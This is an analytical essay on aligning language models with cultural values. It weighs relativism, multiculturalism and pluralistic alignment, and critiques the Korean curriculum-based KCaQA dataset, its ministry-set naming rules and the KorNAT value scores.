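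Relativists have two better replies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* sets out the first, that moral claims can be relative to a standpoint that belongs to no actual community. On this view, changing citizenship is wrong from a standpoint that puts family duty first and permissible from one that puts personal freedom first, and there is no further fact about whether it is wrong. The second reply, from Wong, is that some moral conflicts have no single right answer, and a good morality tells people how to live with them. He calls this accommodation, and it includes learning from the other side, compromising where possible and preserving the relationship.

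Both replies seem to me to succeed as defences of relativism, which never promised everyone exactly one answer.

However, they don't help a developer choose a stance. The first leaves the choice of standpoint open, and the second recommends a way of handling the conflict. Accommodation would suit the pupil rather well, since a model could help her work out what the passport means to her grandmother and whether some compromise would satisfy them both. But the model would be advising her on the disagreement without asserting either group's view.

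A developer who wants a model to defer to local norms needs a moral argument beyond the claim that nobody is in a position to judge. Most philosophers deny that deference follows from that claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing tolerance. If moral truth varies between groups, then "people ought to respect other groups' norms" may itself be true for some groups and false for others.

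### Group rights and the people inside the group

Political philosophers looked for such an argument in the debate about multiculturalism. Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) gives the standard liberal case for group rights. It argues that freedom means choosing among ways of life, and that people need a culture, with its language and institutions, to make those choices available and meaningful. A state can't be neutral about culture, because it has to pick an official language, public holidays and a version of history to teach. The state's choices usually favour the majority, so minorities may need special rights to make their own cultures as secure.

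Kymlicka supports protecting a group from the decisions of the wider society, but generally opposes letting a group restrict its own members' basic liberties. This distinction applies well to language models. Making sure that a model in Japan can properly explain the Korean minority's account of the annexation protects that minority. If the model refused to tell the pupil how to become a Japanese citizen because Korean community leaders disapproved, it would be helping those leaders restrict her.

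In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Susan Moller Okin argued that most cultures are to some degree built around men's control of women, and that much of this control takes place at home. A group can therefore respect its members' formal liberties in public while daughters get less schooling and less say over whom they marry. Group rights can also strengthen whoever speaks for the group, often older men. Okin wanted less powerful members, especially young women, to have a real part in negotiating such rights. Her critics replied that she was too quick to see minority cultures as worse than the Western majority and paid too little attention to women who value their traditions and reinterpret them from within.

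Okin's point about spokesmen holds despite that criticism, and it applies to any dataset meant to represent a community. A developer who wants "the view of Koreans in Japan" will probably start with the statements of the main Korean organisations because they are easy to find, but those statements don't include the pupil's opinion. A nation's official views likewise come from the people with the most power to state them.

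In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), Anne Phillips objects that both sides often treat a culture as a sealed unit with fixed content that explains what its members do. This happens mostly to minorities. When a Japanese classmate disobeys her parents, people ask for her reasons, but when the pupil does, they are likely to see a clash between Korean and Japanese culture. Phillips still defends multicultural policies, but bases them on the rights of individuals instead of cultures. Her objection is a good reason to distrust any answer that begins "As a Korean, you...". *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) applies a similar view to language models. People take part in overlapping traditions that change through contact, so a claim about a population needs different evidence from a claim about one speaker.

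Kymlicka's supporters can answer that talking only about individuals leaves the majority's advantage in place. If a developer drops "the Korean minority" as a category, its model will give everyone in Japan the majority's view rather than a neutral one. A model can avoid both faults if it can describe the views of the various groups and lets the user say which group, if any, speaks for her.

### Fair principles and three kinds of pluralism

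In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. He reasons that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so even if someone found the true moral theory, building it into AI would impose it on everyone who rejected it. He considers three ways to look for fair principles. The first starts from values that already have wide support across cultures, such as human rights. The second asks what principles people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will turn out to be. The third combines people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

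The veil of ignorance gives its most definite result in the pupil's case. People who didn't know whether they would be Japanese, South Korean or a Korean living in Japan would have little reason to let each government decide a model's answers about its own past. They would more likely want to hear both positions and the evidence for each. They might still accept the state's authority on other questions, such as tax rules, so Gabriel's approach doesn't rule out official sources in general.

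*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a fair procedure can produce bad principles. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often do social harm, and that if the parties to an agreement hold unacceptable values, the procedure may endorse them. The paper would therefore allow models to adapt to different values only above an objective moral floor. That handles the case of the woman whose community would send her back to a violent husband. It works less well where people disagree about where the floor is, as they do in many of the hardest cultural disputes. Gabriel's appeal to human rights already supplies a floor of sorts, and support for those rights across cultures gives it some claim to fairness.

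Computer scientists have mostly approached the problem through pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that can serve people with different values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton pluralist model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society finds acceptable, presents the whole range of reasonable views. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model matches a population, so that if 70 per cent of people hold a view, about 70 per cent of its answers express it.

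Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers, so the pupil would see both governments' positions and, ideally, how historians and lawyers have assessed them. The weakness of this approach is that someone must decide which views are reasonable, and the pupil never sees the views they exclude.

Under steerable pluralism, she could ask for the annexation as Koreans in Japan remember it and then for the Japanese government's case. The answer she gets depends largely on who steers the model. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as a matter of the user's sovereignty, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts adapting a model to a particular culture as steering, which a developer may have done before the user types anything. Fine-tuning a model on one country's curriculum is steering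 of this second kind, and it can leave users less able to steer the model back.

Distributional pluralism is the most measurable form of pluralism, but it suits her least. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses people's recorded values on each question, whereas an earlier method weighted models of separate communities by their share of the population. The newer method is more precise, but the developer must still choose a population. Korean nationals make up well under one per cent of the people in Japan, so if only they held a view, a model that matched Japan's population would express it in fewer than one answer in a hundred. If the developer chose South Korea's population instead, the model would match people most of whom have never lived as a minority.

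*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this hidden choice explicit by separating how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Choosing one of the three forms settles only how the model responds. The paper also identifies a combination that researchers have not yet developed much, in which a model presents the range of views within a single group. The pupil would then hear how Koreans in Japan disagree with one another about the annexation or about taking citizenship. This would also partly meet Okin's and Phillips's objections, provided that the data included people other than the group's spokesmen.

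*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that all three forms account too little for how societies organise and contest values. It borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people hold opinions from positions of unequal power. A survey can record that a ministry official and a Korean pupil disagree, but it counts each as one response and leaves out that only the official can change what schools teach. The paper leaves building and testing a system based on this idea to later work, so it is more useful as a criticism than as a method.

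*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises the more practical objection that researchers usually assess pluralism over a set of answers, whereas each user sees one conversation. A model could match a population's views perfectly across a million users and still give the pupil a single confident view. It could also give her a balanced account, then abandon it as soon as she replied that her teacher called the annexation perfectly legal. The paper proposes testing whether a model still presents the disagreement after a user pushes back. By that standard, a good reply to the pupil would acknowledge that the Japanese government shares her teacher's view and explain again why South Korea rejects it.

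## How a national curriculum is turned into training data

Developers usually fine-tune an assistant on example questions with good answers, but a curriculum contains neither. Haneul Yoo, Won Ik Cho, Geunhye Kim and Jiyoon Han designed CuCu, a method in which language models read the curriculum's learning outcomes and write the questions and answers. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* describes the method and the resulting dataset, KCaQA, which has 34,128 question-and-answer pairs about South Korea in Korean, English, Chinese and Japanese. The curriculum only partly determines the dataset's content, because at almost every step someone or something else also influences what counts as a Korean answer.

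### From learning outcomes to questions

The researchers started with South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum for primary, middle and high schools, and extracted 357 learning outcomes from it. The curriculum covers history, geography, politics, economics, law and international relations, and its drafting was itself politically disputed.

The researchers didn't use the other twelve subjects, on the ground that most of what these teach is the same everywhere. That is plainly true of mathematics but less obvious for Moral Education, which they left out because they think it mainly offers general social philosophy and theory and doesn't aim at Korean values. One learning outcome from an ethics course of this kind supports their view. It asks pupils to "criticise or justify" the death penalty, and it contains no Korean answer for a model to learn. But Moral Education also has lessons on duties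 within the family and on reunification with North Korea, which aren't general philosophy. KCaQA is meant to convey Korean norms, yet it omits the one subject in which Korean schools teach norms directly, so any values it contains have to come from history, law and the other subjects it includes.

For each learning outcome, Solar Pro 2, a model from the Korean company Upstage, writes one casual question in Korean. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the question from 1 to 5 for how well it reflects the outcome and suggests improvements, and Solar revises it, for up to five rounds. The researchers used different models for writing and judging so that the judge wouldn't favour its own style.

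GPT-4o then removes questions that aren't specific to Korea. For example, it removes "What are the general causes of colonialism?" but keeps a question about how Korean society changed under Japanese rule. After this step, 158 of the 357 learning outcomes (44 per cent) remain.

The filter clearly changes what the questions are about. The researchers measured how much the topics in KCaQA differ from those in a general Korean question set, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). KCaQA scored 0.807, and the questions the filter discarded scored 0.343. These scores don't measure a difference in values, though, and the filter may have removed questions that leave room for judgement. One discarded question asks for the pros and cons of democracy. A question that was kept asks what the three branches of South Korea's government do and why the separation of powers is important,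 which assumes that it is important. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the filter has no instruction to keep open questions.

Next, a model paraphrases each surviving question twice and writes all three phrasings in three versions. One version mentions no country, one refers to "our society", and one names Korea. The version without a country is meant to teach the model being trained that someone who asks in Korean means South Korea. That will usually be right, though not for a Korean speaker in Yanbian, China. One of the researchers, who grew up and went to school in Korea, then checks and edits the questions by hand. Finally, a model translates the version that names Korea into English, Chinese and Japanese. It doesn't translate the other two, because "our society" would mean a different society in Japanese.

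The sums are as follows:

- 158 learning outcomes × 3 phrasings × (3 Korean versions + 3 translations) = 2,844 questions
- 2,844 questions × 3 levels of answer × 4 answering models = 34,128 pairs

The total of 34,128 pairs matches four answering models each writing three responses to every question. The paper explains the total only as three responses to each question, which would give 8,532 pairs.

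### One learning outcome and its answers

The answers come from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Basic answers have two or three short sentences for young children, intermediate answers have four to six sentences for high school students, and advanced answers have six to twelve sentences for educated adults. A judging model checks each answer's language, difficulty and fit with the learning outcome, and sends it back for revision up to five times.

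In one learning outcome for the third and fourth years of primary school, pupils identify recent social changes and explore how these have affected daily life. The criterion attached to it lists low birth rates, an ageing population and digital technology as examples, and calls for lessons that build pupils' capacity to respond to change. CuCu turned this into a question from someone who wonders how these three changes affect everyday life and how to adapt.

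The basic answer is that there are fewer babies and more adults, so it is more important for families to spend time together, and that it is good when everyone helps each other. The intermediate answer describes growing use of childcare services and more families living with grandparents, and recommends a culture where generations support one another. The advanced answer gives statistics, warns of pressure on pensions, and proposes flexible working hours, payments to encourage births, and better childcare.

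Very little of this is in the curriculum. The learning outcome doesn't include the claims that family time matters more than it used to or that the state should pay people to have children. Koreans disagree about whether such payments work or are a proper use of public money. The advanced answer also leaves out immigration, the most obvious alternative response to a shrinking population and a contested one. The curriculum does frame the answers, as a defender of the method could point out, by presenting these changes as something for society to adapt to. But that stance has little content, and the answering models added the rest.

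They supplied the facts too, and got some of them wrong. The advanced answer gives South Korea's 2023 fertility rate as 0.78 children per woman, but that was the 2022 figure. The 2023 rate was 0.72. The claim that more families are living with grandparents conflicts with a decades-long decline in three-generation households. No authority approved these sentences, although a public authority approved the learning outcome.

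### Norms from outside the curriculum

The researchers published their full instructions to the models, which show where other norms come in. They describe the filter as keeping questions that reflect "social consensus institutionalized in Korean society", but they instruct GPT-4o to check whether a question "Reflects typical Korean ways of thinking", which is a different standard. A reader can check the first standard against laws and public institutions, but to apply the second, an American company's model has to rely on whatever it picked up from its training data about how Koreans think. A question that mostly occurs to members of a minority could be rejected as untypical. Anne Phillips's objection to treating a culture as a sealed unit applies here too.

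The researchers instructed the answering models to reflect how someone educated under the Korean curriculum "would commonly think and explain social issues". According to the instructions, this person shows empathy before analysing where appropriate, reasons cautiously, and prefers practical suggestions to abstract theory. For advanced answers, the models should adopt perspectives common among well-educated Korean adults. The curriculum does not describe such a person. The researchers wrote a short description, and three Chinese models and an American one filled in the details. Chinese and American models both tend to lean towards American values, so the views that KCaQA attributes to well-educated Korean adults may be partly American.

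The clearest case is a rule about place names. South Korea controls a group of islets it calls Dokdo, which Japan claims as Takeshima. The sea around them is the East Sea to South Koreans and the Sea of Japan to the Japanese. The judging model must check that an answer that mentions Takeshima also uses "Dokdo", and that one that mentions the Sea of Japan also gives "East Sea". The revising model must correct any answer that breaks the rule. The rubric for human reviewers and the final quality check goes further, with a criterion for whether questions and answers follow the "desired stance" of South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on sensitive territorial issues.

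This is because the curriculum is a Korean document for Korean schools and has little reason to specify what a model should call Dokdo in Japanese. South Korean schools also teach that the islets are Korean territory, so the ministry and the curriculum don't conflict here. One question in KCaQA asks the model to explain why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, which assumes the conclusion before any rule about names applies.

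Even so, the rule makes the dataset rely on the authority of the Foreign Ministry, not just the Ministry of Education. Both are public authorities, but the Foreign Ministry's job is to argue South Korea's side in disputes with other governments, and a state's claim to settle a model's answer is weakest in those disputes. The rule also didn't work reliably, since some Japanese answers still used only "Takeshima".

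The quality scores for KCaQA depend on the same rubric. GPT-5.2 gave the dataset an average of 8.56 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness. Human reviewers gave a sample of Korean pairs 9.65 and a sample of English pairs 8.73. These scores are good evidence that the answers follow the rubric, but much weaker evidence that Koreans in general would accept them, because the rubric defines appropriateness partly as agreement with a ministry. The human reviewers had also all grown up in Korea and spent at least five years under the national curriculum whose outlook the dataset is meant to reproduce.

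### The training experiment

To test whether KCaQA changes a model, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, on advanced answers in Korean. They trained other copies on four alternatives: descriptions of Korean culture drawn from TikTok and Reddit, a translated set of general questions and answers, the plain text of the curriculum, and a version of CuCu that didn't use the curriculum. Each training set had 1,030 examples, about 3 per cent as many as the full KCaQA.

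The table gives the scores before and after training; higher is better. For KCaQA-Open, a smaller variant, the researchers used the open model GLM-5.1 instead of GPT-4o and skipped the paraphrasing and human editing.

| Training data | CLIcK | BLEnD | CulturalBench | KorNAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Qwen3-14B) | 0.587 | 0.842 | 0.585 | 0.679 |
| KCaQA | 0.662 | 0.891 | 0.634 | 0.744 |
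| KCaQA-Open | 0.658 | 0.887 | 0.631 | 0.742 |

The first three columns test cultural knowledge. KorNAT, as used here, tests values by comparing a model's opinions with those of Koreans in a large survey. KCaQA did better than all four alternatives, including the plain curriculum text. KCaQA-Open scored almost the same as KCaQA, which suggests that the paraphrasing and human editing had little measurable effect on these scores.

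In *CLIcK*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on Korean language and culture and labelled each question with the knowledge needed to answer it. The gain on CLIcK from fine-tuning on the national curriculum is real but unsurprising, because the questions come from official Korean exams and textbooks, and the curriculum prepares a model for that kind of material.

The version of CuCu that had no curriculum provides a more revealing comparison. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to invent 15 learning outcomes for each of ten topics, such as Korean history, law and traditions, and showed it some real outcomes from non-cultural subjects as examples. The 150 invented outcomes then went through the later stages of the same process, from paraphrasing to the final revision of the answers. On CLIcK, the model trained on the resulting data scored 0.636, the original model 0.587, and the model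 trained on the real curriculum 0.662. On KorNAT, the scores were 0.736, 0.679 and 0.744, in the same order.

About two thirds of the improvement in knowledge and nearly nine tenths of the improvement in values appeared without the curriculum. The curriculum added 0.026 on CLIcK and 0.008 on KorNAT.

A difference of 0.008 is too small to rely on. The researchers report one training run for each dataset, with a single random seed, 42, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if they drew another 1,030 examples and trained again. Rewording the instructions can also change scores by more than 0.008, as it typically did for five of the seven models that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested on the value questions in *KorNAT*, using five wordings. The gap on CLIcK is larger and is to be expected, since a real curriculum covers more of the material in Korean exams.

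Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that GPT-5.2 was probably trained on a great deal of text about Korean schooling, so its invented outcomes may partly reproduce the real ones from memory. In that case, the experiment doesn't compare using a curriculum with using none. It still suggests that a developer who only wants a higher KorNAT score doesn't need the official document.

They could also say that the curriculum is there to justify the stance, not to raise scores. A developer whose model gives a disputed answer can defend it by citing an approved learning outcome, but not by citing one that GPT-5.2 made up. No benchmark can test that argument. But it only works for stances that the learning outcome contains, and in the example about birth rates, most of the stances came from somewhere else.

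The case for using such training to improve knowledge has also weakened since then. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a CLIcK score of 90.7 out of 100 for the company's new model, built under a government programme for sovereign AI. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with no special focus on Korea, scored 89.2. The testing conditions may have differed from those of the KCaQA experiment, but that would hardly explain a gap of more than twenty points. Large models can now answer most CLIcK questions correctly, wherever their developers are based.

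Upstage also ran a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, in which reviewers preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1 per cent of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6 per cent. The company argues that part of the lead arises because some correct answers depend on the culture, including "which perspective a contested Korean issue deserves". This assumes that a contested issue has a correct perspective, and someone has to decide what it is. Upstage's report does not cover the data for the first two stages of fine-tuning. KCaQA is better in this respect, because anyone who dislikes one of its answers can look up the learning outcome and instructions used to produce it.

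### What a KorNAT score means

KorNAT has 4,000 questions about social values and 6,000 on general knowledge. To write the value questions, Lee and colleagues collected 1,644 keywords from reports on social conflict and from a year of Korean news, and had GPT-3.5 draft questions from related news articles. Human editors revised the drafts twice. The researchers then surveyed 6,174 Koreans, who answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each question received about 219 answers. The researchers discarded answers from careless respondents and weighted the rest by age, gender, education, region and income to match the population.

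A model gets no simple right or wrong on these questions. It earns the share of respondents who gave the same answer it did, and its score is the average over all questions:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the share of Koreans who chose the model's answer to question i. If 55 per cent agree with a statement, 15 per cent are neutral and 30 per cent disagree, a model scores 0.55 for agreeing and 0.30 for disagreeing.

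A model can therefore score 1 only if Koreans are unanimous on every question. The best strategy is to choose the most popular answer every time, and its score is the average share of Koreans who chose that answer. This maximum is 0.450 with five options. The KCaQA experiment used three options, merging the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement, which raises the maximum to 0.626. Google's PaLM-2 scored 0.532, the highest of the seven models in 2024.

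Every KorNAT score in the KCaQA experiment is above this ceiling. Even the original Qwen3-14B scored 0.679, which is mathematically impossible on the full set of questions with the published formula. Yoo and colleagues say they followed the three-option setting but don't explain clearly how they calculated the scores. They may have counted how often the model chose the most popular answer, which could give any score up to 1. They may also have used a subset of questions on which Koreans agree more, or divided the scores by the ceiling. If they treated every model the same way, the ranking in the experiment can still be right. But 0.744 can't be read as the share of Koreans who agree with the model, or compared with the scores from 2024.

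A model can also score higher without reflecting Korean values more closely. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how someone from Korea would respond, its score on the three-option version rose from 0.435 to 0.503. Asking how someone from the United States would respond raised it to 0.486, three quarters of the same gain. The American instruction made almost no difference for GPT-4, so the effect isn't general. Either instruction may have pushed GPT-3.5 to take sides, which usually scores higher on this test than staying neutral. Fine-tuning on almost any confident answers about Korea might do something similar, which would help explain why the invented learning outcomes worked so well.

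Choosing how to score neutral answers means deciding how a model should handle contested topics. Lee and colleagues offer another version of the score, in which only "neutral" earns credit when neither agreement nor disagreement has a majority. HyperCLOVA X, a model that the Korean company Naver trained extensively on Korean text, scored 0.318 on the three-option version, well behind PaLM-2. On the version that rewards neutrality, it came first with 0.414, and PaLM-2 fell to 0.302. HyperCLOVA X tended to stay neutral where opinion was divided. Which model is better aligned with South Korea depends on whether a model should side with the largest group or stay neutral when the country is split, and that can't be determined from the survey.

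KorNAT measures something other than general ability. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2*, ranked Korean models on nine tests and found that scores on the KorNAT value questions had little or weakly negative correlation with the other results. So developers can't expect a model to match Korean opinion just because it gets better at mathematics or following instructions.

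A deeper problem is that KorNAT scores models on their agreement with the public, while the argument for a curriculum rests on expert authorship and official approval. Where the public and the curriculum differ, a model that follows the curriculum faithfully should lose points. A rise or fall in the score therefore can't show whether a model has learned the curriculum's stance. KorNAT also has official approval, from a body that reviews datasets for the Korean government. That approval covers the quality of the data and not the opinions in it, but it still means a developer can find more than one officially approved account of what Koreans value.

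### Kazakhstan and Estonia

Other projects have used official sources for less contentious purposes. In *Instruction Tuning on Public Government and Cultural Data for Low-Resource Language* (2025), Nurkhan Laiyk and colleagues built a Kazakh dataset of about 10,600 examples from government and cultural texts. GPT-4o drafted the examples and people checked every one. Fine-tuning on the dataset improved results for the Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families of open models.

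Much of that material concerns laws, public services and how the state works. Whatever people think of a government, it is the best source on how to apply for its own documents, and a model that repeats its instructions is reporting a fact. The government would have much less authority on whether a law is just or how Kazakhs should remember Soviet rule. The checking is also more thorough than for KCaQA, where people reviewed all the Korean pairs but only samples in the other languages.

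Estonia's project uses a curriculum for a different purpose. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students in February 2026 that incorporated local curricula and teaching approaches. The announcement gives no results, but it does set limits on localisation, which may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. If the law requires the model to omit something, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Any added information must also be marked.

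An Estonian curriculum can therefore set what the assistant teaches a fifteen-year-old and in what order, but it isn't supposed to determine which side of a dispute the assistant takes. Some of KCaQA would probably meet that standard. A balanced answer could give both names for the sea between Korea and Japan, since that is a matter of language. An answer that sets out only South Korea's case for Dokdo would not meet the standard, because it changes the balance of what the user hears.

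## The argument for official education standards and its rivals

Yoo and colleagues never set out a formal argument for using a curriculum, but *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* contains most of the pieces of one. It describes national curricula as the careful work of experts, which governments in many countries publish. A curriculum lists the topics a society thinks important, and it also limits how an answer may frame them. Spelled out, the argument would be:

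1. A model that serves a society should follow that society's stance on a contested topic, where the society has one.
2. The national curriculum states that stance, because experts wrote it and a public authority approved it.
3. No other available source states it better.
4. So the curriculum should ground the model's answers on contested topics.

The first premise is doubtful for people who belong to more than one society, like the pupil in Osaka. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if "stance" means the same thing throughout. A society's stance could be what most of its people think, what its laws and courts have decided, or what it wants children to learn. The first premise is plausible in either of the first two senses, but a curriculum records what a state wants children to learn. The second premise is therefore justified only if there is reason to believe that adults also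 think this or have agreed to it. The two reasons given are expertise and official approval.

### What the experts know

People who write curricula usually know a subject, how to teach it, or both. A historian can establish which Koreans worked for the Japanese colonial government and what they did there. A specialist in primary education can tell whether ten-year-olds will follow the story. Neither kind of training settles how harshly to judge those Koreans. Historians probably judge better because they know what pressures people were under, but historians who know the same facts still disagree about the blame.

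Plato thought that people who know what is good should rule and, in particular, control education. The American political philosopher Amy Gutmann rejects this in *Democratic Education* (1987, revised 1999), one of the main modern works on who may decide what schools teach. Her central reason, quoted in Hauptli's course notes on the book, *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education* (2026), is that being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority over education, because parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on their values whether or not those values are correct. Gutmann also expects public debate to produce more enlightened policies than "unaccountable educational experts" would, because debate brings in the concerns of many communities.

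A defender of official standards might answer that curriculum writers only record what their society has already settled, rather than decide what is right. But that job requires knowing what Koreans think, and survey researchers know more about that than historians do. A more promising answer is that the experts keep out mistakes while the public authority's approval makes the curriculum legitimate. The argument then depends mostly on that approval.

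Approval by itself isn't enough either. Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, cites imperial China, where for thirteen centuries a centralised state supported schools and ran thorough examinations for public office. At its best, the system let talented people rise. It had learned officials and the full backing of the state, so it would pass the test in the second premise. Gutmann objects that the state had taken over a decision that belonged to citizens.

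South Korea is a democracy, so its government's approval counts for much more. Even there, a minister's signature shows only that the government adopted a text, not that the society holds the views in it. Gutmann warns against assuming that any state, even a democratic one, is the "collective self" of its society, because there is no such self, only many individuals who need a fair way of living together. Yoo and colleagues make a similar concession about their own source, the 2022 curriculum, which they think reflects an institutional consensus but not a unanimous view.

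### From pupils to adults

Even if the curriculum has full democratic authority, that authority covers only what schools teach children, and most people who use a language model are adults.

Gutmann explains why the difference matters. Education is a way of governing people, and a democracy may govern its children because they will later help to govern it. Citizens, parents and professional educators share this authority, and together they decide how their society will carry on into the next generation, a process Gutmann calls "conscious social reproduction".

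The authority has two limits. Under the principle of nonrepression, nobody may use education to restrict rational thought about different ways of life and kinds of society. Under the principle of nondiscrimination, nobody may deny any child who can be educated an education good enough for taking part in democratic politics. Both principles allow schools to promote some values. Gutmann wants schools to teach honesty, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, because people can't deliberate together without these values.

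The authority also ends when children become adults. Once people have been governed as children, Gutmann writes, "they must have a right to govern themselves". *Democratic Education* applies this even to adults who know too little to take a proper part in politics. Gutmann regards their ignorance as a serious problem for democracy but denies that the state may send them back to school. Gutmann's reason, in a passage that Hauptli (2026) quotes in *Supplement for Sixth Class*, is that democracy first requires treating adults "as sovereign citizens".

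If the state may not make adults with poor civic knowledge take civics lessons, its right to decide what children learn about Dokdo hardly gives it a right to decide what adults hear. Parents and citizens may have an interest in passing on values to their own society's children, but it would be odd to claim the same interest in the opinions of fellow adults. KCaQA is not just a resource for schools, since a third of its answers are for adults, including professionals, and the training experiment used only those answers.

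Gutmann's view of good teaching raises a further problem, even for a model that children use. *Democracy & Democratic Education* praises a lesson at a public high school in Brooklyn in which the teacher asked whether the United States was right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The teacher kept asking the pupils for their reasons instead of lecturing. They argued heatedly, and most of them tried out different points of view. Gutmann thinks the most important result of such a lesson is that pupils become more willing and able to argue about politics while respecting reasonable differences. A model could learn from that lesson how to question a user, but the lesson wouldn't provide an official American stance on Hiroshima.

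A defender of the curriculum has at least three replies. One is that nobody has to use the model. A curriculum-based assistant would be like a public library, which citizens fund through taxes but don't have to use. This reply works if people know where the answers come from and can easily go elsewhere. It works less well if the model is built into public services, or if fine-tuning has made it worse at presenting the other side when a user asks, as happened in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues.

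The defender can also quote Gutmann, who extends public authority over culture beyond schools. *Democratic Education* supports public funding of the arts for adults, if citizens approve it democratically, and argues that television should be mainly under public control because it shapes popular culture so strongly. A model that millions of people consult every day might shape it just as strongly, which seems to me a good argument for some public say over such models. But Gutmann would limit public control of television by the same rule against repression, and Hauptli adds that in the current climate such control could endanger democratic culture. Public control also doesn't mean following the school curriculum. The BBC, for example, is a public broadcaster, but nobody expects its reporting on the British Empire to follow the history syllabus for English schools.

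The last reply is that adults will get somebody's values from a model anyway. Models already lean towards American answers, and a Korean voter has more influence over the Korean curriculum than over a company in California. This is fair, but it only shows that a curriculum may be better than doing nothing, while the third premise requires it to be better than every other source a developer could use.

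### Leaving controversies to someone else

Yoo and colleagues also have a defence that doesn't depend on the curriculum being right. They accept that South Korea's curriculum is not free of controversy and warn that a model may inherit or amplify its biases, but they keep controversial topics in the dataset and let the answers follow the curriculum. They "do not independently adjudicate unresolved controversies" because, they argue, doing so would require further subjective judgements and could add another source of bias.

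This argument has some merit, because a handful of computational linguists have no mandate to decide how South Korea should remember its past, and if they tried, their own politics would probably show.

Choosing whom to defer to is already a judgement, and it often decides the controversy. Japan's curriculum guidelines present the islets Koreans call Dokdo as Japanese territory. If a team in Tokyo applied the same method, its model would contradict the Korean one, and both teams could truthfully say that they had added no opinion of their own. Yoo and colleagues also leave out North Korea's educational standards, which is reasonable for a South Korean dataset but settles in advance the question of who started the Korean War. For the names of disputed places, they chose the Foreign Ministry as a second authority.

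Defenders can reply that choosing a source once, in advance, is better than making hundreds of separate judgements along the way. A developer who decides each dispute separately can favour the side he likes every time, and outsiders will struggle to notice. If he commits to a published source, he has to accept some results he dislikes, and critics can check whether he did. Judges similarly apply statutes they would have voted against.

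I think this reply partly succeeds. Orlowski and colleagues complain that AI developers collect "cultural data" without stating what they are aligning a model to, so that the model ends up defining the culture. Naming a source is clearly better. But the reply only supports committing to some source, which could equally be a survey, a constitution or the conclusions of a citizens' assembly. A developer still needs the second and third premises to justify choosing the curriculum.

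A developer who wanted to avoid ruling on disputes would also write different answers. One KCaQA question is why Dokdo belongs to South Korea. A model could reply that South Korea and Japan both claim the islets, then give each government's reasons. Presenting only one government's case would be taking a side. Yoo and colleagues partly support this approach when they write that answers should, where relevant, distinguish established evidence from interpretation. Describing a dispute also takes judgement, since someone has to decide which views to include, but it shows the user more than one view.

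Models are unlikely to correct a badly chosen source. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' open-ended answers with documented norms of behaviour in different countries. When the researchers named only the country, between 58 and 75 per cent of the answers matched the documented norm, depending on the model. When they supplied a norm that contradicted the documented one, the rate fell to 18 per cent for a Llama model, 16 per cent for Gemma and 43 per cent for Qwen. All three did worse than they had with no cultural information. The models were somewhat less likely to follow the supplied norm for countries they had more knowledge of, but they mostly followed what they were given, so whoever picks the source has a great deal of control over the answer.

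### The other sources

The third premise depends on what else is available. The table compares a curriculum with six rivals.

| Source | Whose view it records | Coverage | How people can challenge it | How current it is | What happens to disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National curriculum | A ministry, with expert advice | Wide on history and institutions, thin on private life | Mainly while the ministry is revising it | Years between revisions | Often one account, sometimes an instruction to argue both sides |
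| Opinion surveys | A sample of residents | Only the questions asked | By criticising the method or running another survey | As old as the last round of interviews | The results give the size of each camp |
| Online communities | People who post, including foreigners | Wide on manners and daily life | By replying, though the dataset may never change | Fresh until someone collects the posts | It survives, but frequent posters count for more |
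| Constitutions and statutes | Legislators and courts | Rights, duties and procedures | Through courts, elections and amendments | In force until changed, sometimes long out of date | One rule binds everybody |
| UNESCO frameworks | Officials and member governments | Very wide and very general | Mostly through governments | Revisions are rare | General wording avoids it |
| Citizens' assemblies | A small group of residents | Broad principles, few particular disputes | By arguing in the assembly, or pressing for a new one | As old as the last meeting | Members discuss it, and then a majority usually decides |
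| Company principles | The company's staff | Whatever the company chooses | By public criticism, without a vote | The company can change them at any time | The company decides |

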